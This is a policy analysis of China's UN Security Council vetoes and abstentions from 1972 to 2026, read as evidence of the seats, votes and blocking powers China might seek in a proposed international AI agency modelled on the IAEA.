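# China's Security Council vetoes and sovereignty doctrine as a guide to what it would demand in an international AI agency

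## What would an AI agency decide, and why look at China's vetoes?

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would set rules for advanced artificial intelligence, inspect whether states and companies follow them, or respond when someone breaks them. No worldwide organisation has such powers over states today. China and the United States lead the field, so an agency without either of them would miss much of what it was created to govern. China's terms for joining therefore matter in practice. Those terms are decision rights: seats, votes, blocking power, and a say over budget, staff, inspections and penalties. China's conduct in the United Nations Security Council, where it is one of five states that can each defeat a resolution alone, is one source of evidence about what it might want.

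Several proposals for such a body appeared in 2026. In May OpenAI backed a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to agree by the following year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight, The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposed an agency that would support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting without licensing every model. A coalition of willing states would start work first, so that Washington and Beijing could not hold up the process at the outset.

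The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described the United States as unconvinced that AI needs global controls, and China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. A UN framework could have almost any voting rules, since the UN system includes both assemblies where every state has one vote and a Security Council where five states have vetoes.

### The nuclear model and its list of decisions

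The usual model for an AI agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspection system, known as safeguards, is the precedent that writers on AI governance cite most often, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states and had nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in place.

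Brundage says in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that one key ingredient of an AI version of the IAEA is knowing where the biggest data centres are and being able to inspect them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would add an incentive to comply by letting only countries that follow the agency's safeguards import the most advanced chips.

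The analogy has many critics. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities, and AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects objections that include the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the speed of AI development. A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) is modeled instead on the chemical weapons inspectorate, and adds inspections that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically, so no state would have to accuse another. These disputes are mostly about how inspectors would work. Whichever model the drafters chose, somebody would still have to make the decisions in the table below, which lists them beside the voting rules in the IAEA's 1956 statute. The IAEA has two governing bodies, a General Conference of all members and a smaller Board of Governors.

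| Decision | What it would mean for AI | IAEA rule |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member | Which states join | Board recommends; Conference approves by simple majority |
| Choose a board | Which states run the agency between annual meetings | Outgoing board designates the most technologically advanced members; Conference elects the rest |
| Choose a head | Who directs the staff and inspectors | Board appoints, Conference approves; four-year term |
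| Set the budget | How many inspectors the agency can afford | Two-thirds in both bodies |
| Adopt standards | Safety tests, or limits on the size of training runs | Simple majority; standards reach a state's own activities only if it takes agency help or asks for them |
| Order an inspection | Sending people into a data centre | No vote on individual visits; inspectors go in under agreements with the state |
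| Find a violation | Declaring that a state broke the rules | Simple majority of the Board |
| Penalise, or refer | Cutting off assistance or chips; passing the case to the UN | Board can suspend assistance and reports the case to the Security Council; suspending membership rights takes two-thirds of the Conference |
| Amend the treaty | Changing any of the above | Two-thirds of the Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of members; binds everyone |

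No single state has a veto anywhere in that last column. China sits on the IAEA's board and has lost votes there. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations by 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, and China voted against, according to the Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. Reporting that finding to the Security Council required a further decision, which the board made only in September 2026. China voted against that too and lost by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

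The rule for board seats is more favorable to large states. A country among the most advanced in nuclear technology keeps its seat by designation, without having to win an election. An AI agency that copied this rule would give China a lasting seat without naming China in its treaty.

Some designs go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its governing council would start with two members, the United States and China. The council would appoint the head, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections (visits to a site where someone suspects cheating), all by consensus, and each member could also veto decisions of the technical staff. As the draft is worded, a challenge inspection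 inside China would need China's agreement. In an emergency, the head could act alone to tighten or loosen limits on AI training, but only for thirty days. An American group has therefore already proposed giving China a veto, in a treaty it hoped both powers might sign.

### How many members it takes to block

Voting rules differ mainly in how many members must object before a decision fails. The smallest group that can do it is the blocking minority. If a decision needs *k* votes in favour out of *n*, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can stop it by withholding theirs. Take an agency board of fifteen, with every member present and voting yes or no:

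| Rule | Needed to pass | Fewest members who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state veto | The usual majority, and no vote against from the veto holder | 1, if it is the holder |
| Consensus | No formal objection from anyone | 1, whichever it is |
| Two-thirds | 10 votes | 6 |
| Nine of fifteen | 9 votes | 7 |
| Simple majority | 8 votes | 8 |
| Weighted votes, 85% threshold (one member holds 16%, the other fourteen 6% each) | 85% of the votes | 1 if it is the large member, otherwise 3 |

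Under either of the first two rows, a veto or consensus, China could block a decision alone. A veto belongs only to named states, whereas consensus lets any of the fifteen members block, including a small state that wants to hold out for a concession. To block a decision under a two-thirds rule, China would need five partners, and under a simple majority it would need seven.

The weighted example follows the International Monetary Fund. Amendments and changes to members' quotas there need 85% of the votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block them, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Weighted votes can also let one member pass decisions alone. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a plan for jointly building highly capable AI, the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough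 to pass any decision that needs only a simple majority.

How a voting rule treats abstentions can matter as much as the fraction it requires. The IAEA counts majorities of members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain. The June 2025 finding on Iran therefore passed with 19 of 22 votes, enough even for a two-thirds majority. It would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds of the whole board, because at least 33 members took part and it would have needed at least 22 votes. A state that expects to have more sympathisers than open allies should care a great deal about which formula the treaty uses.

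*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips that could enforce agreed rules themselves, gives a reason specific to AI why a major power would insist on being able to block decisions alone. A majority could write a rule that throttles the type of chip or model that one country mainly uses, or could force a leading developer to share its technology. Any major state without enough votes to block such rules therefore has a strong incentive to negotiate an effective veto, whatever the treaty calls it. The paper also argues that states worried about one country gaining too much power might prefer a rule that lets a large majority overrule anyone, provided they are unsure which country that will be. This counterargument is weak for China and the United States, which can hardly be unsure.

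The general pattern in Forethought's overview is consistent with this. Requiring unanimity makes it easy to persuade states to join but hard to act afterwards, while majority voting does the reverse. The strictest voting rules usually apply to decisions about money, security and amendments.

### Voting in the Security Council

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Voting System*, a resolution on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. A permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft would otherwise pass. In December 2014 the United States voted against a draft on Palestine, but this was not a veto because the draft had only eight votes in favour and would have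 failed anyway (Sievers and Daws, 2015, *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*).

A permanent member can withhold approval from a resolution without blocking it by abstaining. The Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", which could be read to mean that all five must vote yes, but since 1946 the Council has not treated abstentions as vetoes, and the International Court of Justice endorsed that practice in 1971. *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) gives an extreme case from 1973, when a resolution passed with no permanent member in favour because four abstained and China did not take part.

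Beijing has held China's seat, and the veto that comes with it, since October 1971. The General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to transfer the seat from the Republic of China, the government that had retreated to Taiwan. *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (Thant, 1971) conveyed the text of the resolution to the Council.

That veto would matter to an AI agency even if the agency's own treaty gave China no special rights. The IAEA has little power to punish anyone without the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or a friendly state. If an AI agency also referred violations to the Council, China could already block sanctions there and would have less need to demand a new veto over penalties. It might then focus its bargaining on the earlier steps, inspections and findings, where the IAEA model gives it one vote among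 many.

### The inference, and what is wrong with it

China vetoes Security Council drafts that cross a line it cares about. It would probably care about the same lines in an AI agency, so it would likely ask for blocking power over the decisions that could cross them and accept weaker rights over the rest.

There are decent reasons to take Council votes seriously as evidence. A state has reason not to cast a veto lightly, because a veto is public and leaves the state answerable for the result. Security Council Report's *The Veto* notes that sponsors sometimes force a vote on a doomed draft to put everyone's position on record. Members also explain their votes in the chamber, so their stated reasons can be compared with how they voted. Those explanations need some care, because members can make the same complaint and vote differently. After the 2014 vote on Palestine, the United States, which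 voted against, Britain, which abstained, and France, which voted in favour, all complained about how the sponsors had handled the draft.

The record is also incomplete. Many drafts never reach a vote because a permanent member has threatened a veto, and most of those threats are undocumented. The recorded vetoes are the cases where the sponsors went ahead anyway, which may well be the more dramatic ones.

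A more serious difficulty is that the two situations differ. The People's Republic inherited its veto from a rule written in 1945, four years before it was founded, so having the veto is no evidence of what Beijing would ask for in a new treaty, or what it would trade away to get it. China has also used the veto mostly on other countries' affairs, Syria's more than any other's, whereas an AI agency would send inspectors into Chinese data centres and might pass judgement on Chinese companies. The Council record can hardly show how China behaves when it is the target, because other states have little reason to table a resolution against a country that can veto it. A government wary of intrusion abroad would probably be warier still of intrusion at home, but this is a guess about motives that the votes alone cannot confirm.

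Almost any large state would like a veto over an agency that could inspect it, so it is safe to predict that China would want blocking power without studying China. According to Forethought's overview, the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, failed to bring in the United States because it would not adopt weighted voting. The Council record is useful only if it distinguishes between kinds of decisions, for instance by showing that China resists sanctions and forced access but lets budgets, expert reports or technical standards through.

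That can be checked against cases where China helped write the rules or decided about inspectors, including the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it founded with other states in July 2026. If China accepted majority voting on sensitive matters when it could have written a stricter rule, its habits in the Security Council are a poor guide to its demands.

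## What has China vetoed, and how did the pattern change?

China cast 21 vetoes between August 1972 and September 2026, the first three alone and the other 18 with Russia. Five came in the 39 years before October 2011 and 16 in the 15 years from then on, including 10 on Syria.

The dates up to 2024 in the table below come from the *Security Council* veto list kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, and the tallies from 1997 to 2024 come from Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto*. The 2026 vote on Hormuz comes from UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ RESOLUTION* (2026), and the 2026 vote on Iran from Lederer's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The Iran veto was still the Council's latest on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), and China had cast no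 further veto by early December.

| Date | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Aug 1972 | Admit Bangladesh to the UN | 11–1–3 | China |
| 10 Jan 1997 | Send 155 ceasefire observers to Guatemala | 14–1–0 | China |
| 25 Feb 1999 | Extend a peacekeeping force in Macedonia | 13–1–1 | China |
| 12 Jan 2007 | Call on Myanmar to free prisoners and stop attacks on civilians | 9–3–3 | China, Russia |
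| 11 Jul 2008 | Condemn election violence in Zimbabwe and impose sanctions | 9–5–1 | China, Russia |
| 4 Oct 2011 | Condemn Syria's crackdown and warn of further measures | 9–2–4 | China, Russia |
| 4 Feb 2012 | Back an Arab League plan for political transition in Syria | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 19 Jul 2012 | Extend the observer mission in Syria and threaten sanctions | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |
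| 22 May 2014 | Refer Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 5 Dec 2016 | Call for a seven-day halt to attacks in Aleppo, Syria | 11–3–1 | China, Russia |
| 28 Feb 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical weapons in Syria | 9–3–3 | China, Russia |
| 28 Feb 2019 | Call for new elections and aid access in Venezuela | 9–3–3 | China, Russia |
| 19 Sep 2019 | Demand a ceasefire in Idlib, Syria | 12–2–1 | China, Russia |
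| 20 Dec 2019 | Renew UN aid deliveries across Syria's borders | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 7 Jul 2020 | Renew them again, for twelve months | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 10 Jul 2020 | Renew them for six months | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 26 May 2022 | Tighten sanctions on North Korea | 13–2–0 | China, Russia |
| 25 Oct 2023 | Call for humanitarian pauses in Gaza (US draft) | 10–3–2 | China, Russia |
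| 22 Mar 2024 | Support a ceasefire in Gaza tied to a hostage deal (US draft) | 11–3–1 | China, Russia |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Encourage escorts for shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |
| 17 Sep 2026 | Extend the panel of experts on Iran sanctions | 11–2–2 | China, Russia |

Other sources give different totals for two reasons. In December 1955 the government in Taipei, which then held China's seat, vetoed Mongolia's application to join the UN, and some lists credit that vote to "China". On 10 September 1972, Beijing and Moscow both voted against an amendment to a draft on the Middle East, and sources disagree on whether those votes were vetoes. Dawn's *China, Russia cast rare veto against US*, a 2007 newspaper report, evidently counted them, since it said the two had not cast a double veto since 1972. The UN library lists only the United States for that day, for vetoing the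 draft itself. The library does not treat such cases consistently, since it lists three separate American vetoes for 10 May 1985, all on parts of one text about Nicaragua. Adding both disputed Chinese votes to the table gives a total of 23.

A two-thirds voting rule would have protected China far less than its veto did. In 16 of the 21 cases, the draft had at least ten votes, which is two-thirds of the full Council. The other five drafts (Myanmar, Zimbabwe, Venezuela, and Syria in October 2011 and February 2017) had exactly nine, so a two-thirds rule would have stopped them without a veto. If the Council ignored abstentions, as the IAEA does when it counts majorities, the rule would have stopped only the Zimbabwe draft, which had nine of the fourteen votes cast. These counts somewhat exaggerate China's weakness, because the list leaves out drafts that fell short of nine votes and because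 members that expect a veto can vote yes without having to live with the result. But many of the yes votes would have to have been insincere to change the conclusion.

### Bangladesh and the two Taiwan vetoes

In 1972 China vetoed Bangladesh's application for UN membership on behalf of its ally Pakistan, from which Bangladesh had broken away the year before. China objected that Indian troops and Pakistani prisoners of war had not yet gone home, as UN resolutions required. Pakistan recognised Bangladesh in early 1974, and China allowed the application to pass that summer.

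The next two vetoes punished small countries for their ties with Taiwan. Guatemala had just ended a 36-year civil war and wanted UN observers to verify the ceasefire. It also recognised Taiwan, had backed its campaign for a place in the UN, and had invited Taiwanese representatives to the signing of the peace accords. China said fairly openly that these were its reasons for objecting. The other fourteen Council members voted for the mission, but China vetoed it. Ten days later, after talks between China and Guatemala, the Council unanimously approved a mission of the same 155 observers, and Guatemala kept its relations with Taiwan.

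Macedonia opened diplomatic relations with Taipei in January 1999, and China broke off its own relations with Macedonia in response. In late February, China vetoed the renewal of a UN force stationed on Macedonia's borders to keep the wars in neighbouring Yugoslavia from spreading. This time it gave a technical reason, that the situation in Macedonia had stabilised and the force had done its job. Hardly anyone believed this, given the timing. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo less than a month later. Unlike the Guatemalan mission, the force was never restored.

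Both host governments wanted the UN there, so the principle of non-interference gave China no reason to object. China used its veto on a question unrelated to Taiwan to penalise governments for recognising Taipei. It has not repeated the tactic in the Security Council since 1999, though it has rarely had occasion to, because few countries still recognise Taipei. An occasion might arise immediately in an AI agency, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and the drafters could hardly avoid deciding whether its officials take part.

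### Myanmar: is it the Council's business?

China cast its next veto nearly eight years later, this time with Russia, against a mild text proposed by the United States and Britain. The UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2007) on Myanmar backed mediation by the Secretary-General and asked him to report back within six months. It called on the military government to stop attacking civilians in ethnic minority regions. It also called for a political dialogue and the release of all political prisoners, including the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. It neither imposed nor threatened sanctions.

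The Charter gives the Security Council responsibility for international peace and security, so the sponsors needed to link Myanmar's government to problems beyond its borders. The draft cited "transnational risks": HIV/AIDS, avian flu, and trafficking in drugs and people. Myanmar's ambassador complained that an earlier version had described these risks as threats.

China's ambassador, Wang Guangya, disputed that Myanmar's domestic problems made it a threat to regional security. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5619th meeting* (2007), Wang conceded that Myanmar had serious problems with refugees, child labour, disease, human rights and drugs. But Wang argued that these were mainly the internal affair of a sovereign state, and that Myanmar's immediate neighbours did not regard them as a danger to the region. Many other countries had similar problems, Wang said, and if that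 made a country a regional threat, the Council might also need to take up the situations in all 191 other member states. Wang was content for other parts of the UN to work on Myanmar, and supported the Secretary-General's mediation and the appointment of a special representative.

Britain's ambassador, Emyr Jones Parry, agreed that this was the central issue: "Our disagreement is one of competence." Britain thought the situation did threaten regional peace, and the American delegate pointed to the refugees, narcotics and disease crossing Myanmar's borders. Ghana noted that the Council had dealt with many conflicts inside states in recent years.

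China's premise had more support than the 9 to 3 vote suggests. South Africa voted no because it thought the matter belonged to the Human Rights Council, and it declined to comment on the draft's content. Indonesia and Qatar abstained on similar grounds. Congo said it had intended to vote against the draft but abstained in a spirit of reconciliation. Panama voted in favour but stated its understanding that Myanmar was not a threat to international peace.

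China vetoed a text that would have imposed nothing on anyone, because in China's view the Council had no jurisdiction. This suggests that China would fight over an AI agency's scope (which activities it may discuss and judge) even if the agency had no power to punish, which makes this veto one of the more useful in the table for forecasting.

The Council had put Myanmar on its agenda in September 2006 by a procedural vote, to which the veto does not apply. Wang said that China strongly opposed this step too, but China could veto only the resolution. If China remembers this, it would want a say over an AI agency's agenda as well as its decisions.

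In July 2008, after a violent presidential election in Zimbabwe, a draft resolution would have condemned the government, imposed an arms embargo, and placed travel bans and asset freezes on President Robert Mugabe and other leading figures. China and Russia vetoed it, again arguing that an internal crisis was no threat to international peace. South Africa, the neighbour leading the mediation, also voted against it, as did Libya and Viet Nam.

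### Ten vetoes on Syria

China could point to the region's support over both Myanmar and Zimbabwe. Over Syria it gave that up.

The uprising against President Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011. The first draft resolution, in October, would have condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations" and warned of measures under the Charter if the situation did not improve (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown on Anti-Government*, 2011). In *Explanation of Vote by Ambassador Susan E. Rice* (2011), Rice protested on behalf of the United States that the vetoed text did not even mention sanctions. The text did not use the word, but the measures it warned of were those in Article 41 of the Charter, which the Council uses to impose sanctions.

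By February 2012 the sponsors had removed nearly everything that Russia and China had complained about. Britain's ambassador said at the UN Security Council's *6711th meeting* (2012) that they had cut a passage expressing concern about weapons and a mention of the Arab League's own sanctions, and had added assurances against military intervention and regime change. India and South Africa, which had both abstained in October, voted for the new draft, and India noted that it expressly ruled out the use of force. The Arab League had asked for the resolution, and Morocco submitted it for the Arab states. Thirteen members voted in favour, and only China and Russia voted against.

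China's ambassador, Li Baodong, gave two reasons: pressing the Syrian government towards "a prejudged result of the dialogue" would complicate matters, and the Council should not vote while its members were seriously divided. Li also backed Russia's amendments, which would have asked the opposition to distance itself from extremist groups and made the army's withdrawal from cities conditional on an end to attacks by armed groups. A few days earlier, Beijing Review (2012), a Chinese state magazine, had quoted Li as firmly opposing the use of force in Syria and any attempt to push through "regime change" there.

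The French ambassador called the accusation of regime change patently false. The draft itself did not remove anyone from power, but it endorsed the Arab League's decision of 22 January, which called on Assad to hand power to a deputy while a unity government prepared elections. Whether the draft imposed an outcome therefore depended on how much weight one gave to the Council's endorsement of the League's plan, and China gave it a lot.

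In July 2012 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Syria. According to the United Nations, the text would have extended the UN observer mission for 45 days and threatened sanctions unless the government pulled its troops and heavy weapons out of population centres within ten days. That demand was made under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that makes Council decisions enforceable. Li said the text "completely goes against" the aim of a peaceful settlement, according to *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria* (Zhang, 2012) in the state newspaper China Daily. The next day the Council unanimously extended the observer mission for 30 days without the sanctions threat, so China had objected to the threat.

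In May 2014, China blocked a referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court on grounds of judicial sovereignty, arguing that prosecuting crimes was primarily the job of the state concerned. In 2016 and 2017, it objected mainly to timing, saying that members needed longer to agree on Aleppo and that investigators had not finished their work on chemical weapons.

The last three Syria vetoes concerned aid, and they are more relevant to inspections than the others. In July 2014 China joined the Council in authorising UN convoys to enter Syria through four border crossings. The UN had to notify the Syrian government but did not need its consent. By December 2019 Assad had regained most of the country, and China and Russia vetoed a renewal that would have kept three crossings open. They vetoed two more renewals in July 2020. Chinese diplomats said that cross-border aid had to respect Syria's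 sovereignty, and blamed Western sanctions for much of the hardship. The Council then kept two crossings open after the December veto and one after the July vetoes, with China abstaining both times.

China once voted to let foreigners into a country without that government's permission, for a limited purpose and in an emergency. It later helped to end most of that access. It could do so because the mandate expired at fixed intervals and each renewal needed China's and Russia's consent. An inspection mandate that lapses unless members renew it would give the same power to any member that can block renewal.

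### From Venezuela to Gaza

In February 2019 China and Russia vetoed an American draft that called for new presidential elections in Venezuela. Much like the Myanmar draft, it was a judgement on how a government held power, and South Africa again voted with China and Russia.

The North Korean veto was a bigger departure. Between 2006 and 2017 China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea, its neighbour and ally, including bans on coal exports and limits on oil. In May 2022, after a series of missile tests, it vetoed further limits and argued that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to talks. China's relations with Washington had become much worse by then. No new doctrine explains the change, because sovereignty and non-interference were already Chinese principles when it voted for the earlier sanctions.

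On Gaza, by contrast, China vetoed two American drafts that it said did too little. The first, in October 2023, called for humanitarian pauses but not a ceasefire. The second, in March 2024, described a ceasefire as imperative but did not plainly demand one. The Council's Arab member also voted against each draft, the United Arab Emirates in 2023 and Algeria in 2024. Three days after the second veto, China voted for a resolution that did demand a ceasefire. These two vetoes do not fit a reading of China's record as a defence of states against outside interference.

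### The Strait of Hormuz

About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran choked off traffic there after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. Bahrain, acting for the Gulf states, then spent almost three weeks on a resolution to reopen the strait. Kuwait's ambassador later counted six versions, according to UNifeed's *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO* (2026).

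Lederer and Amiri (2026), in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*, described how Bahrain weakened the resolution before the vote. The first version authorised states to use "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for military force. After China, Russia and France objected, Bahrain changed this to defensive means. It then dropped the authorisation altogether and limited the waters covered to the strait itself. In the final version, the Council "strongly encourages" interested states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships, and demands that Iran stop attacking shipping. Bahrain hoped China and Russia would abstain, but both vetoed the resolution.

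In *Explanation of Vote by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu* (Fu, 2026), Fu Cong blamed the United States and Israel for starting the war and said that the draft condemned one side while leaving out the causes. He objected to the passage on armed escorts and to language calling the situation a threat to international peace. He argued that both could be abused while Washington was threatening to destroy a civilisation. He said the Council should learn from "Libya and the Red Sea" and must not give unauthorised military operations a "legal veneer". Fu also criticised Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and its blockade of the strait.

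One of these objections cannot have been decisive, because China had let almost the same language through four weeks earlier. On 11 March, Lederer and Amiri note, it abstained on a resolution that condemned Iran's actions in the strait as a threat to international peace and security. By April, the passage on escorts and the timing had changed. The Council voted hours before a deadline that President Donald Trump had set for Iran to reopen the waterway or face attacks on its power plants and bridges. The text only encouraged escorts, which made it legally weak, but warships operating near a hostile coast under a Council resolution might well have ended up in combat.

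Kong Qingjiang, a Chinese law professor writing for the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), defended the veto on this ground, arguing that the escort provisions could serve as legal cover for intervention and repeat the mistakes of Libya and the Red Sea. The Red Sea reference is to January 2024, when a Council resolution on attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement took note of states' right to defend their ships. China abstained, and American and British forces began bombing Yemen within two days of the resolution's adoption.

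The veto set China against all the Gulf monarchies, which sell it a great deal of oil. Pakistan, its partner in a five-point peace plan for the same war, abstained rather than vote with China. The General Assembly now holds a debate after every veto. In the April debate, the American ambassador accused China and Russia of shielding a sponsor of terrorism, while Iran called the vetoes "timely, justified and necessary". Fu told the Assembly that China's vote had helped to create the conditions for the temporary ceasefire that followed.

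### Why did the vetoes multiply?

The usual explanation starts with Libya. On 17 March 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians, with China and Russia abstaining. NATO's air campaign continued until rebels had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. The China-MENA Newsletter's *China's Veto in the UNSC* says Beijing and Moscow immediately regretted abstaining, and it treats the campaign as the background to the Hormuz vote. The Hudson Institute's *After veto what China can still do to ease Assad out* says a sense of betrayal over Libya influenced the Syria veto of July 2012.

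The timing fits well, since Tripoli fell to the rebels in August 2011 and China cast its first Syria veto in October. China also voted to refer Libya to the International Criminal Court in February 2011, but vetoed the same step for Syria in May 2014. The two cases are not perfectly comparable, because Syria had a Russian patron and Libya did not, but China's position had clearly hardened.

Libya cannot explain the vetoes on Myanmar and Zimbabwe, which came earlier and rested on much the same reasoning as the later ones. Two weeks after the Libya vote, Sun (2011) argued in *China's Acquiescence on UNSCR 1973* that the abstention was not a change of principle, and that Beijing already saw the bombing as fresh proof that "humanitarian intervention" was a Western tool for removing unfriendly governments. On this reading, Libya confirmed an old suspicion, and China kept the same principles but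 became less willing to abstain when it had doubts. Libya is also convenient for China to cite because it puts the blame on NATO. Li did not mention Libya when explaining the veto of February 2012, and when Fu brought it up in 2026, he did not add that China had let the resolution pass. Libya also has little to do with the vetoes over aid convoys, sanctions on North Korea or the wording of a ceasefire in Gaza.

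Fear of regime change is a broader version of the same idea, and it explains more of the vetoes in the table. The drafts on Myanmar, Zimbabwe and Venezuela, and the February 2012 draft on Syria, all touched on who should govern. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Hormuz too, arguing that Trump's threats fed a Chinese fear that any resolution might be used to justify overthrowing the Iranian government. A one-party state has an obvious interest in denying the Council any role in deciding who governs. But this fear doesn't fit the North Korea veto well, because that draft would have reduced the country's oil imports and nobody was proposing to overthrow Kim Jong Un. It also explains the Gaza and Taiwan vetoes no better than the Libya precedent does.

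China has not vetoed alone since 1999. It prefers not to be the only permanent member voting no, because a shared veto does it less diplomatic damage, so Russia's opposition makes a Chinese veto more likely on drafts that China already dislikes. The evidence fits this better than the stronger claim that China simply follows Russia. China did join Russia in vetoing some drafts on Syria, where Russia had an ally and a naval base and China had much less at stake, but it only abstained on eight others that Russia vetoed between 2016 and 2023. Myanmar doesn't fit that claim either, because it borders China and mattered far more to Beijing than to Moscow. In an AI agency, China might not have Russia voting with it, because Russia is a minor power in AI and could easily be absent from a small governing board.

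Several scholars look instead at how China wants others to see it. Courtney Fung's *China and Intervention at the UN Security Council* (2019) argues that Beijing seeks status with both the great powers and the developing countries, and tends to give way when both groups press for action. Rosemary Foot's *China, the UN, and Human Protection* (2020) treats image as one influence alongside beliefs and power. Joel Wuthnow's *Chinese Diplomacy and the UN Security Council: Beyond the Veto* (2013) puts more weight on the bargaining before a vote, when China can get a draft weakened and then let it pass.

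Concern for status explains the vetoes of 2007 and 2008 well. Myanmar's neighbours opposed Council action, as did the Non-Aligned Movement of 118 states, so a veto did little harm to China's standing among developing countries. China also showed some injured pride. After the Myanmar vote, Wang told reporters that the United States acted as if it were the only permanent member, Dawn reported. Status explains the February 2012 veto poorly, because the Arab League, India, South Africa and the three Western permanent members were all on the other side. Concern for status should have led China to abstain, but it vetoed. In eleven of the eighteen joint vetoes no other member voted no, and in six of those eleven nobody abstained either. China evidently dislikes isolation less than it dislikes certain resolutions. The Hormuz veto is similarly hard to reconcile with Wuthnow's emphasis, because China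 got most of the changes that bargaining could bring and still voted no.

The Lowy Institute attributes China's vote on Hormuz to both principle and calculation. A long war threatened the exports on which China's economy depends, and Beijing did not want Trump's upcoming visit to take place during active fighting. But the institute also argues that each veto weakens the one security body in which China has equal standing with the United States. That gives China a reason for restraint, which may be why it still abstains more readily than Russia does.

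The United States, Britain and France voted for all eighteen jointly vetoed drafts in the table, including those on Gaza. The Council's rules partly explain this, since an American no vote alone would have blocked any of them. But the pattern still describes when China uses its veto, which is when a Western-backed draft has enough votes to pass and China has no other reliable way to stop it.

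## When does China abstain instead of vetoing?

China lets most resolutions through, including many it dislikes. *China's Voting Behavior in the UN Security Council* (Shichor 2007) counts three Chinese vetoes between December 1971 and August 2006, compared with 76 by the United States, 24 by Britain, 14 by France and 13 by Moscow. Lynch found that 93% of the resolutions that came before the Council from 1999 to 2009 passed unanimously, 5% passed with abstentions and 2% failed. At least one other permanent member abstained more often than China.

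### Russia's lone vetoes

Since 1999, China has vetoed drafts only alongside Russia, so its votes on drafts that Russia vetoed show what it does when it would not have to veto alone. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library lists 20 drafts that Russia vetoed without China between June 2009 and November 2024, and Russia vetoed another, on Western Sahara, in October 2026. China abstained on 20 of these 21 and voted for the other, a 2024 draft on the civil war in Sudan. The two countries have also cast 18 joint vetoes since 2007, so China joined a little under half of Russia's 39 vetoes in that period.

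The table below shows selected votes. The Georgia vote comes from the United Nations (2009), the Crimea vote from the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Text Urging Member States Not to Recognize* (2014), and the Western Sahara vote from Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain*. *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* (2018) lists China's votes on Syria in 2016 and 2018.

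| Date | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Jun 2009 | Extend the UN observer mission in Georgia by two weeks | 10–1–4 | Abstained |
| 15 Mar 2014 | Urge states not to recognise the referendum in Crimea | 13–1–1 | Abstained |
| 29 Jul 2015 | Create a tribunal for the shooting down of flight MH17 over Ukraine | 11–1–3 | Abstained |
| 8 Oct 2016 | Call for an end to the bombing of Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
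| 10 Apr 2018 | Investigate who used chemical weapons in Syria | 12–2–1 | Abstained |
| 25 Feb 2022 | Deplore the invasion of Ukraine and demand withdrawal | 11–1–3 | Abstained |
| 8 Jul 2022 | Renew the last aid crossing into Syria | 13–1–1 | Abstained |
| 18 Nov 2024 | Call for an end to fighting in Sudan | 14–1–0 | In favour |
| 30 Oct 2026 | Renew and reshape the UN mission in Western Sahara | 11–1–3 | Abstained |

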